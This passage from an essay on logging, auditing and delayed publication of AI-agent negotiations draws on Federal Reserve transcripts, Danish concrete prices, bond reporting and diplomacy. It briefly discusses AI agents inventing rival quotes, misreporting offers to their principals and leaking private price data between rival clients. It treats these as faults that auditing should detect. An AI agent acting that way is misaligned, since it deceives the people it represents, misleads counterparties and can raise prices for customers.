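People may object to being watched even when the watcher is honest and the data are safe. FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection* quotes Peirce on the right to take part in the market "unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing". Opening records only after a complaint respects this principle better than random sampling does, but it will miss any fault the victim can't see, including most false reports by agents to their principals.

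The effect on bargaining is harder to predict. Prat's model gives some reason for optimism, because the auditor reads the record only once the outcome is known. In Pan and colleagues' study, passive users didn't change payouts, though they weren't auditors. But a vendor that loses customers over bad findings will adjust its agent to avoid them. The agent might stop lying about rival quotes, which is the purpose of the audit. It might also give up legitimate bluffs, or ask its manager to approve every small concession so nobody can blame it later.

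How much auditing weakens an agent's bargaining position probably depends on what the auditor counts as a fault. If the rules prohibit invented facts but let an agent conceal or understate the highest price it can pay, the agent can still bargain hard. If they penalize every gap between what the agent wrote and what it knew, an agent that offers $70 but can pay more would have to admit this or refuse to answer when the supplier asks, and either reply would help the supplier.

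## Publishing the record after a delay

Outsiders who can't read a negotiation record have to trust the auditor's account of it. If the record were published after a fixed delay, they could check both the auditor and the agent. Ideally, the delay would last until the contents no longer mattered to the negotiating parties.

Delaying publication until after the deal is signed protects the deal itself. Once the manufacturer and the supplier have signed at $92, the supplier can't use the manufacturer's $100 limit to raise the price of that contract. A board that learns of a concession a year later can't refuse to approve it, so the agent has less reason to posture during the talks. Readers also see each offer alongside its result, which in Prat's model makes it safer to let them judge the agent's choices.

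A delay gives less protection once the negotiation is over. The supplier can still use the buyer's old limit when the contract comes up for renewal, and the managers who set that limit may still have careers to protect when the record is published. How much a delay protects them depends on how quickly the information becomes outdated and how far ahead they look.

### How long an old price limit stays useful

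Suppose a rival wants to undercut the supplier on the next contract. The rival knows from public figures on wages and materials only that the supplier's floor, its reservation price, is between $40 and $80, with every price in that range equally likely. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is 40/√12, or about $11.50. The rival then reads a newly released record showing that the floor was $60 at the last negotiation.

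The supplier's costs have changed since then. Assume that its floor drifts at random, with a standard deviation of $3 times the square root of the months passed. After four months the old figure is typically off by $6, and after nine months by $9. The error reaches $11.50 when

3 × √*t* = 11.55, so *t* = (11.55 / 3)² ≈ 14.8 months

So after about 15 months, the old figure alone is no better a guide than the public range. But a careful rival would combine the two, which would keep the record somewhat useful for longer.

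| Age of the record | Typical error using the old figure alone | Typical error using it with the public range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $5.20 | $5.20 |
| 12 months | $10.40 | $9.00 |
| 15 months | $11.60 | $9.40 |
| 60 months | $23.20 | $11.00 |

At 15 months the record still cuts the careful rival's error by almost a fifth. After five years it makes hardly any difference.

The answer depends heavily on the drift. If the floor moved by only $1 times the square root of the number of months, the old figure would take about 11 years to become as poor a guide as the public range. At $6, it would take less than four months. A single waiting period for every contract would therefore expose some firms and keep other records closed longer than necessary.

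### The Federal Reserve's five-year rule

The best evidence on delayed publication comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Its 19 members, 12 of whom have a vote at any one time, meet in private eight times a year. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, when the committee was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that typed transcripts had survived in an archive. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended the rule to new ones.

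Staff recorded the meetings both before and after 1993, but after 1993 members expected the public to read their words one day. The episode therefore comes close to separating the effect of publishing a record from that of keeping one, which the experiments on AI agents have not yet done. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) recounts that Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, feared the public record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

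The transcripts show more disagreement than the votes. Meade (2005) studied the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and found that voting members objected to the proposed interest rate 11.8% of the time. They objected to the proposed "bias", the committee's leaning about its next move, 19.1% of the time. Only 7.5% of official votes were dissents.

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) reports that members of the Federal Open Market Committee became more reluctant to voice dissent after 1993, once they expected transcripts of their meetings to be published. A 2004 version of the paper reports the effect for opinions on both the interest rate and the policy bias. But the economy also changed after 1993, and members may have had less to disagree about.

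To deal with this problem, Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans in the same meetings. A change in the economy should affect what everybody says, while the prospect of publication should matter most to members who have not yet made their reputations. The researchers followed the 19 people who were on the committee in late 1993, from four years before the change to four years after it. They analyzed the opening discussion of the economy, which members prepare for, separately from the less scripted debate on interest rates.

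The table gives the change in a newcomer's behavior after 1993 relative to that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the earlier average.

| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Debate on interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more, and they raised a wider range of topics in the opening discussion. But once Greenspan had proposed a policy, they spoke up less often, kept to fewer topics and used language that suggested slightly less dissent. When the researchers treated October 1990 as the date of the change, they found almost none of these effects, so the pattern probably doesn't reflect an older trend.

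Debate also became stiffer across the whole committee. The average member used 30% more words on interest rates but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Ellen Meade, who spent 25 years at the Fed, describes the same shift toward prepared remarks in an interview with Hays, *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*. She isn't sure the shift ended real debate, since people can also argue through prepared statements.

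### Whether less dissent meant worse decisions

Hansen and colleagues tried to weigh the better preparation against the lost dissent by measuring influence, which they judged by whether topics a member raised turned up later in what colleagues said. Newcomers' influence grew after 1993, including on Greenspan, and the researchers conclude that more information was gained than lost. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because colleagues can take up a topic without being persuaded, and the person who raised it can be wrong.

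In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) try to estimate whether members gave the right advice, using 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. They too found less disagreement with the chair after 1993. The rate fell by about 10 percentage points from 29% among the governors, who are based in Washington, and by much less among the presidents of the regional Fed banks.

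In the model used by Iaryczower and colleagues, members want to look both competent and unbiased. Publication made members' recommendations less accurate in booms but more accurate in recessions and overall. The main reason was that members held back their personal leanings toward high or low interest rates. If that is right, some of the dissent that disappeared was bias the committee was better off without. But nobody can observe which policy was correct, so Iaryczower and colleagues have to infer it, and their conclusion depends on how accurate the model is.

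Some of the disagreement may also have moved outside the meeting, as it moved to lunches in the Council of the European Union. Calomiris (2020) reports that governors cast 204 dissenting votes from 1957 to 1993, more than the presidents' 169, but only 4 of the 76 cast from 1994 to 2013. Calomiris attributes the drop to members settling embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. Governors could do this because they worked in the same buildings, and one of them, Laurence Meyer, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting.

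The governors may also have stayed silent because they saw little point in a losing vote. The committee's decisions have followed the chair's preferences much more closely than anyone else's, according to UT Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025). Private talks with Greenspan can't explain all of Hansen and colleagues' results, because those results became stronger when the researchers left the governors out.

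In 2014 Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Fed, advised the Bank of England to publish transcripts of the day its committee decides on interest rates, but to stop recording the previous day's discussion, when members think aloud. The Bank agreed, and also chose a longer delay, which Meade puts at seven or eight years.

An auditor could not review any stage of a negotiation between AI agents that went unrecorded. A firm could instead log everything and publish only the formal offers after a delay. The Fed's experience suggests that this might keep people fairly candid, because its committee members knew they were being taped and changed their behavior only when they expected the record to be read. But it would work only as long as everyone believed the rest would stay private, as the committee's members believed about their tapes until 1993.

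### Faster release at the World Trade Organization

Until May 2002, the public waited eight to nine months on average for the World Trade Organization (WTO) to publish most of its documents. New rules adopted that month cut the wait to between six and twelve weeks. The United States had proposed a change in 1998, and protesters at the WTO's Seattle conference in 1999 had demanded more openness.

*International bureaucrats under transparency* (Park and Kim, 2025) examines how the reform affected reports on intellectual property by the WTO's secretariat, the permanent staff who help governments negotiate. Intellectual property is a subject that divides rich and poor countries. After the reform, the secretariat became more likely to issue reports on polarized topics, and national newspapers covered the subject more.

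*International Bureaucrats under the Spotlight*, a 2023 draft of the study, measures polarization on a topic by finding clusters of governments that sponsor documents together. The topic counts as polarized if few governments work across the clusters. On a scale from 0 to 1, patents scored 0.615 and economic development 0.020. The draft covers 182 secretariat documents, 85 from before the reform and 97 from after it. Before the reform, polarization was not clearly linked to whether the secretariat wrote a new document or revised or added to an old one. After the reform, new documents were more common on polarized topics.

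Whether a document is new is a rough measure of initiative, and the growing dispute over access to AIDS drugs in the same years may explain part of the shift. The study is also about a mediator, the secretariat, which had no position of its own to defend and, Park and Kim argue, wanted public support for the organization. A marketplace that runs a mediating agent might respond in the same way if it expected early publication, but a buyer's or supplier's agent has more to hide. The study also does not show whether governments found it easier to reach agreement.

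### Delays that match the risk

Bond markets use much shorter delays, and they often delay only part of the information. Suppose a dealer buys $40 million of a company's bonds from a pension fund and plans to sell them in smaller lots. If other traders learn the size of the purchase immediately, they know the dealer has a lot to sell, so they can hold out for a lower price. The dealer needs secrecy only until it has sold most of the bonds.

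American dealers must report a corporate bond trade within 15 minutes. According to FINRA's *TRACE Reporting Timeframes*, the public sees the trade as soon as it is reported, but the size of a trade above $5 million appears only as "5MM+". For riskier bonds, the cap is $1 million. In September 2025, the SEC approved keeping the 15-minute limit, according to PolicyRisk's *FINRA Keeps 15-Min Deadline for Bond Trade Reports* (2025).

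The European Union's new rules took effect on March 2, 2026, as the financial trade association AFME (2026) announced. The delay depends on the bond and the size of the trade. Since May 4, ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, has let dealers withhold the volume of medium-sized trades in the most liquid group of government bonds until the end of the trading day. For structured finance products, which are typically securities backed by pools of loans, ESMA's final proposal set longer delays of two days for the price and two weeks for the volume. ICMA (2025), another trade association, objected to the two-day limit because so few people trade these products.

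These reports contain finished trades but not the earlier offers or the traders' limits, so the same delays would be far too short for a mandate. A manufacturer could still stagger publication by announcing the unit price at signing, releasing the quantity once it no longer reveals production plans, and waiting longest to publish the $100 limit.

*Digital Accountability can re-legitimate Multilateralism* (Cafiero, Cointet and Mallard, 2025) proposes releasing diplomatic records 6 to 12 months after talks close, far sooner than national archives usually open such files. The release would include agendas, non-sensitive minutes and every draft with its changes marked. An organization could withhold material for longer only for a concrete security reason that others could review, and it would have to log that the material exists. The public currently sees the final text and sponsors of a UN Security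 Council resolution, but not the drafts that would explain its wording.

Releasing drafts instead of conversations protects the most tentative remarks, but a delay of 6 to 12 months seems short for talks that never really end. Governments return to the UN climate negotiations every year, often to argue about the same phrases. If a released draft shows that a country dropped a demand on the last night, the others will press it on the same point at the next session. A weak position in the next round may not count as a security reason for withholding the draft. The proposal is also untested, whereas the Fed has followed its rule for three decades.

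### What changes when agents write and read the records

Hansen and colleagues think that the Fed's five-year delay affects members mainly through their careers, because people will still judge them when the transcripts come out. An AI model has no career, and a firm will probably have replaced its negotiating model within five years. A delay that long may therefore bring neither the caution nor the extra preparation seen at the Fed. The vendor has more reason to care if the record appears while the product is still on sale, so a delay of several months may discipline it more than one of five years. The manager who wrote the mandate could feel pressure under either delay.

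Agents could also make much better use of old records than people can, because they could search thousands of them for patterns overnight. This undermines the 15-month estimate, which assumed that the supplier's floor drifts at random. Suppose the released records show that the floor rises by 50 cents for every point on a public steel index. If the floor was $60 when the index was at 100, and the index is now at 110, the rival can estimate today's floor at $65, even from a three-year-old record.

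Information about how an agent bargains can stay useful longer than any price. A supplier can sometimes infer an agent's limit from the way its concessions shrink, and old records would show the supplier that pattern before new talks begin. The manufacturer's first two offers might then reveal a limit that no released record contains. Records can also reveal people's beliefs, which can outlast many forecasts. UT Austin's analysis finds that committee members who seemed to differ in their tolerance for inflation often differed in their beliefs about how many jobs would be lost by reducing it.

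For the agent's sequence of offers and its written reasoning, the waiting period should therefore start when the firm stops using the model, not when it signs the contract. This delay may still be too short if the next version bargains in much the same way. A firm could test for that by running the old and new models through the same simulated negotiations before the record's release date.

Published records may also end up in the training data of future models. A model could then learn how a particular supplier bargains, even if nobody set out to study that supplier. It might also learn to treat invented deadlines and fake quotes from rivals as normal negotiating tactics. If the supplier later persuades a court to withdraw the record, models already trained on it will be hard to correct. Cafiero and colleagues want systems trained on diplomatic records to keep their prompts and outputs,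 avoid persuasion aimed at identifiable people, and undergo independent testing, but these safeguards would depend on developers following them.

Firms also need a way to ensure that the record is published unaltered and on schedule. After 1993 the Fed's staff began lightly editing the transcripts for readability. A firm with five years to prepare its record could change much more. It should therefore deposit the log's final hash with a third party at signing, so that readers can check the published version against it. A split key could stop either firm from opening the sealed mandates early, and let an auditor and an arbitrator release them on time if a firm refused. Both sides hold the messages, so the contract would have to set a single release date for them.

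## Choosing rules for bargaining between firms

Publishing the prices that firms negotiate can hurt customers, even though customers would seem to have the most to lose from secrecy. Competing sellers can use each other's published prices to stop undercutting one another. This is the strongest reason not to publish commercial bargaining, and a Danish attempt to help builders shows how it can happen.

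### What publication did to the price of concrete

Danish producers of ready-mixed concrete had official price lists but gave confidential discounts averaging more than a quarter. In October 1993 Denmark's Competition Council decided to publish what builders paid, hoping this would lead them to bargain harder. It collected invoices from 18 plants in three regions. For two grades of concrete, it published each plant's list price, average price and average of its five lowest prices, usually with a three-month delay.

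*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) found that the average prices of those grades instead rose by 15–20% within a year, while inflation was 1–2%. Around the city of Aarhus, the jump came between April and July 1994, soon after the first figures appeared. Prices at the four competing plants there had differed from their average by up to 30%, but ended up within about 2–4% of it, and the largest discounts disappeared. The council stopped publishing the figures in December 1996.

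The two suppliers in the earlier example of collusion help explain the result. Each charges $80 for a part that costs $60. A supplier that undercuts gains $800 a month until its rival responds, then loses $900 in every later month. If the rival takes *L* months to find out, perhaps because it blames a slump for its lost sales, the supplier keeps its price high only if

δᴸ ≥ 800 / (800 + 900) ≈ 0.47

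where δ is the weight it gives next month's profit relative to this month's. When the rival finds out after one month, a weight of 47% is enough. After three months the supplier needs a weight of 78%, and after a year 94%. Publication shortens *L*, so even fairly impatient suppliers can keep prices high.

Colluding firms could try to report their discounts to each other, but each would have a reason to lie. Overgaard and Møllgaard observe in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (2007) that the ideal solution for such firms might be a government agency that publishes real prices and can prosecute false reports. A published tamper-evident log would serve them almost as well, because the signatures that let an auditor trust a supplier's record would also let the supplier's rivals trust it.

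Discounts can also disappear without any coordination between sellers. Suppose the supplier in the running example sells 1,000 units a year to the manufacturer and 4,000 to other customers at $85. Selling to the manufacturer at a secret price of $80 earns the supplier $20,000 a year above its $60 floor. If the other customers learn of that price and insist on it too, they save $20,000 a year (4,000 × $5), and the supplier's loss on those sales cancels its gain from the deal. Publication has in effect raised the supplier's reservation price from $60 to $80.

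### How strong the Danish evidence is

Albaek and colleagues doubt that higher demand or costs can explain much of the price increase. Danish concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994 but stayed below its 1991 level. In 1987, plants made over 50% more concrete than in 1994 while using only about 41% of their capacity. Wages hardly moved, and the price of cement fell.

They also admit that their data are thin. They had no prices from before January 1994 and none from regions where the council published nothing. The council held some earlier figures but wouldn't share them. Prices in Copenhagen and Northern Jutland rose much less than in Aarhus. The researchers attribute this to the many Copenhagen plants missing from the sample and the long distances between plants in Jutland. That is plausible, but explaining a pattern after seeing it is weaker evidence than predicting it correctly.

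Two studies cited by Overgaard and Møllgaard offer some support. They found that freight rates for grain rose after Congress made American railroads disclose the terms of individual contracts.

This doesn't mean that every price should be secret. OECD's *Price Transparency* (2001) concludes that open prices generally help buyers, who can compare offers more easily. The danger of sellers coordinating is greatest where a few similar sellers face little threat from newcomers. Many sellers, changing costs and large, irregular orders all make coordination harder. The parts supplier may have only two or three serious rivals, which would make its market more like the Danish concrete market than one with many sellers.

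Publishing tentative offers can be riskier still. Overgaard and Møllgaard describe how American airlines used a shared fare database in which announcements weren't binding. An airline could announce the last day for buying a discount fare and wait to see whether the others did the same. If they didn't, it changed or removed the date without having lost a sale. One such exchange raised some fares by $20 each way on hundreds of routes, worth an estimated $7 million a month to one airline. The airlines settled with the government and stopped announcing these dates. Similarly, if suppliers' agents bargained in public, one could quote $95 to a buyer it never expected to win, just so that its rivals would see the price.

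### Sharing price data through software

Competition law in the United States and the EU prohibits rivals from agreeing on prices. A firm that watches its rivals and independently sets the same price usually breaks no law. Exchanges of private price data are harder to classify. American courts generally weigh the likely effects of an exchange, while European authorities can treat an exchange of planned prices as illegal without proving that it raised prices.

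Software makes such an exchange possible without any contact between the firms. RealPage, a company in Texas, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department alleged that the software relied on private data from competing landlords and had features that limited rent cuts. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage must:

- stop using competitors' private data when it calculates a rent;
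- train its models only on private data that are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases;
- stop surveying landlords for sensitive information;
- accept a monitor appointed by the court.

MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) dates the court's approval to May 18, although its summary describes the approval as preliminary. Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026) reports that a court has approved settlements of nearly $360 million in a separate case brought by renters. None of these settlements established whether the software was illegal.

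The same problem could arise if three rival suppliers bought agents from one vendor. If the vendor's model bargained for one supplier with data on the others' current price floors, the vendor would be passing private information between them, even if the suppliers never spoke. The RealPage terms don't bind such a vendor, but they suggest sensible precautions, such as separating customers' live records and training shared models only on expired contracts at least a year old. The Danish council's three-month delay was evidently too short.

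Agents also make it harder to distinguish public prices from private ones. A related decree from the Justice Department counts an asking rent as public if the landlord gives it to any "natural person" who reasonably appears to be a prospective renter. A discount won after ten rounds of bargaining doesn't fit that description, and a quote that an agent gives only to other agents may not either.

Some states have gone further. California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to every industry. It covers pricing tools that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data, public or private. It bans using such a tool as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it bans coercing another business into following the tool's recommendations. The law covers commercial terms as well as prices, so it could reach a tool that coordinates delivery or payment terms. New York's law,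 in force since December 15, 2025, covers only landlords' use of software that coordinates rents. RealPage sued to block it on free-speech grounds.

Rules can also be too strict. The OECD's *Information sharing in competition policy* (2026) warns that they may discourage legitimate cooperation. For instance, firms might want to pool examples of agents deceiving their principals so that vendors could fix the fault. They could share these safely by first removing prices and names.

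### Who can already demand a commercial record

A price ceiling can be a trade secret in both the United States and the EU if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has commercial value because it is secret. An auditor with a duty of confidentiality can read the mandate without ending this protection, but publishing the mandate ends it. The law covers theft and breaches of confidence, but a supplier that infers the manufacturer's $100 limit from the manufacturer's shrinking concessions has done nothing unlawful.

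Courts can still order a firm to hand over confidential records. In American civil cases, each side can demand the other's relevant records. If the supplier sues because the manufacturer's agent invented a rival quote, the supplier's lawyers can ask for the agent's mandate and reasoning as well as the messages. The judge may let only the supplier's outside lawyers read them, which resembles auditor-only access except that the readers work for the opponent.

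Settlement talks have some legal protection. Suppose the manufacturer claims that a delivery was faulty and the supplier's agent offers $20,000 to end the dispute. Under Rule 408 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the manufacturer can't use that offer in court to prove that the delivery was faulty. The rule doesn't cover ordinary negotiation over a new contract, and it doesn't make the record secret. If the two agents discuss the faulty delivery and next year's price in one conversation, lawyers may later argue over which messages the rule covers. The firms would do better to open a separate, labelled conversation for the dispute.

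Logs also contain personal data, particularly when an agent bargains with a human salesperson. For example, the agent might note that the salesperson seems desperate to meet a quarterly target. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people request a copy of the personal data an organization holds about them, subject to the rights of others. It also requires organizations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. A firm will have trouble meeting these requirements if it stores every remark forever because it might be useful later.

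### The temptation to keep no log

A complete log can cost a firm money even if its agents behave no worse than anyone else's. Suppose 20 of its 2,000 negotiations each contain a false statement that could support a $50,000 claim. Without a log, suppliers would win 5% of these claims, for an expected cost of $50,000. With a log, they would win half, raising the expected cost by $450,000 to $500,000. If the log also helps the firm avoid overpaying by 2% on purchases of $50 million, it saves $1 million and is still worth keeping. On purchases of $10 million, it saves only $200,000, so a manager who considered only the money would switch it off.

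Firms used to be able to object that recording their negotiations was too much work. In the trade magazine Building, a spokesman for RMC, a British concrete producer with 330 plants, said that recording all its quotes would be "a massive barrier to doing almost anything". Recording takes almost no extra work for software that already writes its offers as text, so legal exposure is now the more serious objection.

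American law deals better with destroyed records than with records that were never made. A firm that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant material. If it deliberately destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavorable. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats, many of which disappeared after 24 hours, during its litigation with Epic Games. But a firm that expects no lawsuit can usually choose not to log its agent's reasoning.

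Contracts could narrow this gap. The manufacturer and the supplier could agree that if either can't produce its log after a complaint, the auditor will accept the other's account. They could also agree on smaller penalties for faults that a firm finds and reports itself. Without such terms, the firms that keep the most careful records would face the most claims.

### What consumers should see

A purchasing department can build its own log, but a consumer sees only what the agent's provider chooses to show. The strongest argument for giving consumers the full exchange is that the agent spoke for them. They need the messages to find out whether it revealed their budget or misreported an offer. Few people will read fifty messages about a second-hand bicycle, but they could ask a different company's model to check the messages, or send them to a consumer group that collects exchanges from thousands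 of people.

A marketplace operator can usually see far more. If it hosts both agents, it may hold the buyer's maximum price, the seller's minimum and every offer either side refused. It could use this information to raise its fees or to steer buyers toward sellers who pay for promotion. It can also compare agents across many sales, which is how Anthropic noticed in Project Deal that weaker models were at a disadvantage, something the participants had missed.

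Giving the consumer the record reveals nothing that the seller didn't already choose to send to the consumer's agent. This answers the objection providers may raise that the record includes the other side's words. Any personal details about a private seller deserve more care if the consumer passes the record on. The provider has a reasonable case for withholding its own hidden instructions from competitors, but not the instructions it drew up from the consumer's answers.

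The GDPR lets Europeans obtain much of this material, but they generally have to request it and may wait a month, which is too slow for someone deciding whether to approve a deal. New York requires many sellers to disclose when an algorithm has used a consumer's personal data to set a price. A shopper there may therefore learn that the seller's software personalized the price, but not what their own agent gave away.

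Anthropic is considering some of these questions itself, according to an October 2026 Financial Times report relayed in *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026). The company consulted law firms and explored ideas that included having the user sign a document, much like a power of attorney, setting out the agent's task and rules. It was also weighing how often an agent should check in with its user, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Ifeng adds that the company was studying norms for negotiations between models. Anthropic declined to comment on the Financial Times report, which relied on unnamed sources.

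A signed mandate would give an auditor a fixed text to compare with the messages, but it would omit something important if it didn't name the model. In Project Swap, Colliander reports, agents told to be ruthless scored only 0.02 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than agents told to look after everyone. Upgrading from Anthropic's cheapest model to its stronger Opus model improved results six times as much. Anthropic's researchers suggested that agents may need certification, as human brokers do, and a test of whether they have understood their client.

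### A yearly contract and a busy marketplace

The rules for what to log, and for who may read it and when, are different for the manufacturer's contract and for a marketplace where agents make 10,000 small sales a day. The periods in the table are proposals, not legal requirements.

| Decision | Yearly supply contract | Marketplace with 10,000 sales a day |
|---|---|---|
| What to log | Messages in both firms' logs; mandates, reports and reasoning in each firm's own | Messages and offers with the operator; limits and reports in each user's private account |
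| Who reads it at once | The manager who approves the deal | Each user, for their own agent; software that checks every sale |
| Who may read it later | A jointly appointed auditor | An outside auditor, through random samples and complaints |
| How long to keep it | Messages for five years, reasoning for six months | Messages for 90 days after delivery, prices for longer |
| What to publish | Nothing, unless both firms agree | Grouped prices, and results for each agent model |

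The manufacturer needs to keep its records of negotiating the yearly contract for a long time, because American law generally gives the parties to a sale of goods four years to sue over a breach. A breach in the last month of a one-year contract could therefore lead to a lawsuit almost five years after the signing. The agent's reasoning is more sensitive and less reliable than the other records, so the manufacturer can delete it after six months if no complaint or lawsuit is pending. An auditor should have looked at it by then.

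Outsiders gain little from reading this contract. If the agent missed the supplier's $84 offer and paid $92, the manufacturer bears the loss and so has a strong reason to look for the fault. Publication could also lead the supplier to refuse discounts, or help its rivals match its prices. The main exception is suspected collusion, where a competition authority can demand the records without publishing them.

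If the manufacturer reviews deals one at a time, it might miss that its agent often pays close to its limit. *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else’s* (2026), from the software industry group MACH Alliance, describes a prototype in which a retailer's agent bargains for tents with several suppliers under a secret ceiling of $94. Each company keeps its own signed record, and the matching offer and acceptance prove the deal. In 20 early runs without a competitive rival supplier, any one of which would have looked like a success, the buyer paid $91.88 on average and the full $94 three times.

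The manufacturer signs only one such contract a year, so it can't wait for a pattern to emerge across real negotiations. It should run its agent through many simulated negotiations before the real one. It should also log the rival quotes its agent mentions, since an auditor will need them to tell a real alternative from an invented one. Keeping the ceiling out of the messages takes some care, because a text search can miss a figure written in another format. The MACH Alliance team used a test that compared numbers instead of text, after one private figure appeared as "9.168k".

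The marketplace's log would be cheap to store, but it would hold personal details from 3.65 million sales a year, most of which nobody will dispute. Keeping the messages for 90 days after delivery should be enough for returns and complaints. The operator can then delete them and keep only the price, the date and the model that each side used.

These remaining figures could tell consumers something they can't discover alone. Suppose prices for comparable goods typically vary by 20%, and two agent models each handle 5,000 purchases a day. The operator can estimate the difference between their average prices to within about 0.4% from one day's sales:

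20% × √(1/5,000 + 1/5,000) = 0.4%

The operator could easily detect a 2% disadvantage, but a shopper who makes ten purchases a year would never notice it, because the uncertainty over so few purchases is about 6%. The operator would have to compare the models on similar goods, since people who pay for a better agent may also buy different things. An outside auditor should check the calculation, because an operator that sells its own agent has a reason to make that agent look better.

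Grouped prices are fairly safe to publish where hundreds of small sellers compete. For a product with only three sellers, the operator should combine several products or wait longer before publishing. The OECD's 2001 paper notes that sellers can use price-comparison software to watch each other, and may use it more intensively than shoppers do. Withholding the figures from consumers doesn't help if the sellers' agents collect the same prices every minute.

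### When a public body is the buyer

If a city's purchasing agent pays too much, taxpayers bear the loss. The officials who run the agent may have little reason to find out why it overpaid, and a corrupt official has a reason to hide it. The agent might tell a favored supplier that a bid of $84 would win the contract and tell the others nothing. Comparing the agent's messages to each bidder would reveal this, but reading the signed contract wouldn't.

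A city should therefore publish its instructions to the agent, except its price ceiling, before bidding starts. After the award, it should publish the winning price, the reasons for the choice and the messages to all bidders, with personal data and genuine trade secrets removed. Losing bidders need the reasons sooner than the public does. EU rules generally make public buyers wait at least ten days between announcing a decision and signing the contract, and a bidder that receives the reasons after this waiting period may be too late to stop the deal.

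The OECD paper warns that publishing competing bids makes corruption easier to detect but may also help bidders collude. Suppose three suppliers secretly agree that one will win at $95, but another bids $90. Publishing all the bids would expose the breach immediately, but so would publishing only the winner's name and price, which few governments would want to hide. Publishing the losing bids, perhaps a year later, would let outsiders search for firms that take turns at winning. The city should give its auditor all the bids from the start and keep the ceiling sealed for as long as it expects to buy the same thing at a similar price.

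## Choosing rules for bargaining between states

A state that feels cheated in a negotiation often has no court to go to, unlike a losing bidder, who can sue the city. This makes rules about records harder to enforce between states. Even so, states have more or less followed the rule of publishing their agreements and keeping the talks closed for a century.

In January 1918 the first of Woodrow Wilson's Fourteen Points, a program for ending the First World War, called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at". Two months later Wilson told the Secretary of State that this ruled out secret agreements but allowed private discussion of delicate matters. At Paris in 1919 Wilson settled the main peace terms in private with the leaders of Britain, France and Italy. At first they had an interpreter but no secretary. Maurice Hankey, a British official, became their regular minute-taker in April,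 and the American government published his minutes in the 1940s.

Article 102 of the UN Charter made the first half of Wilson's phrase a legal duty. Members must register every treaty with the UN Secretariat as soon as possible, and the Secretariat publishes it. A state can't rely on an unregistered treaty before any UN body, including the International Court of Justice, but the penalty is mild because the treaty stays valid. The article doesn't cover offers or drafts.

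A signed record of talks can be a binding agreement even if a negotiator did not expect it to be. In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain signed the minutes of a meeting about their territorial dispute. Bahrain's minister later insisted that the minutes only recorded a political understanding, but in 1994 the International Court of Justice ruled that they were a binding agreement. If two states' AI agents sign every entry in a shared log, the log should therefore begin with a statement that nothing in it binds either state until a named official signs.

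### What AI agents would change

So far, governments have disclosed using AI only to help people prepare for negotiations. The Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev recommends this use but said that people must always check the result, according to *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency Prime. Researchers' simulated treaty talks don't show what foreign ministries do. No government has announced that its agent negotiates a text with another state's agent, so there is still time to write the rules before that happens.

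Speed would be the most obvious change. Two agents that sent each other a new draft every 20 seconds would produce 1,440 in eight hours. An official would need 120 hours to read them all at five minutes each, so officials would have to approve the text at a few chosen points and leave most drafts unread.

The agents would also leave a far better record than diplomats do. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy two or three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests. Khrushchev believed that an American ambassador, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet minister that two to four would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean remembered mentioning only eight to ten. The Americans later came down to seven, the Soviets stayed at three, and the treaty of 1963 did not ban underground tests. A shared transcript would have shown what Dean had said, though the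 governments might still have disagreed about the number.

But a full record is also worth more to a thief. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Japan asked for 70% of the American tonnage in large warships. American codebreakers read a telegram from Tokyo that allowed Japan's delegates to accept 60% if they had to. The Americans held firm, and Japan settled for 60%.

That telegram revealed one limit, but an agent's files could reveal far more. A human delegation's instructions are spread across cables, briefing papers and people's memories, while an agent needs them in writing, along with which concessions the state would trade for which. *Contested EU trade governance* (Heldt, 2019) counts 150 officials in 24 groups in the talks on the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a proposed trade agreement between the EU and the United States. If one agent held the instructions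 for all 24 groups, anyone who stole its files would learn which demands the EU would drop first. A government could give each group its own agent, but then no agent could trade a concession on cars for one on cheese without asking someone who knew both groups' instructions.

### What the public will accept

Juhl and Hilpert (2019), in *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, tested whether secrecy makes people like an agreement less even when its content is the same. In July 2017 they asked 2,575 people in Germany to rate an imaginary agreement between the EU and Australia. Half read about a trade agreement that would probably help the German economy but might increase air pollution, and the other half read about an environmental agreement. Within each half, a third read nothing about the talks, a third read that all proposals went online immediately, and a third read that the public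 had no access during the talks and that the results went online afterwards.

| What people read about the talks | Favorable ratings, trade agreement | Favorable ratings, environmental agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 76% |
| All proposals online at once | 56% | 76% |
| Closed talks, results published afterwards | 36% | 57% |

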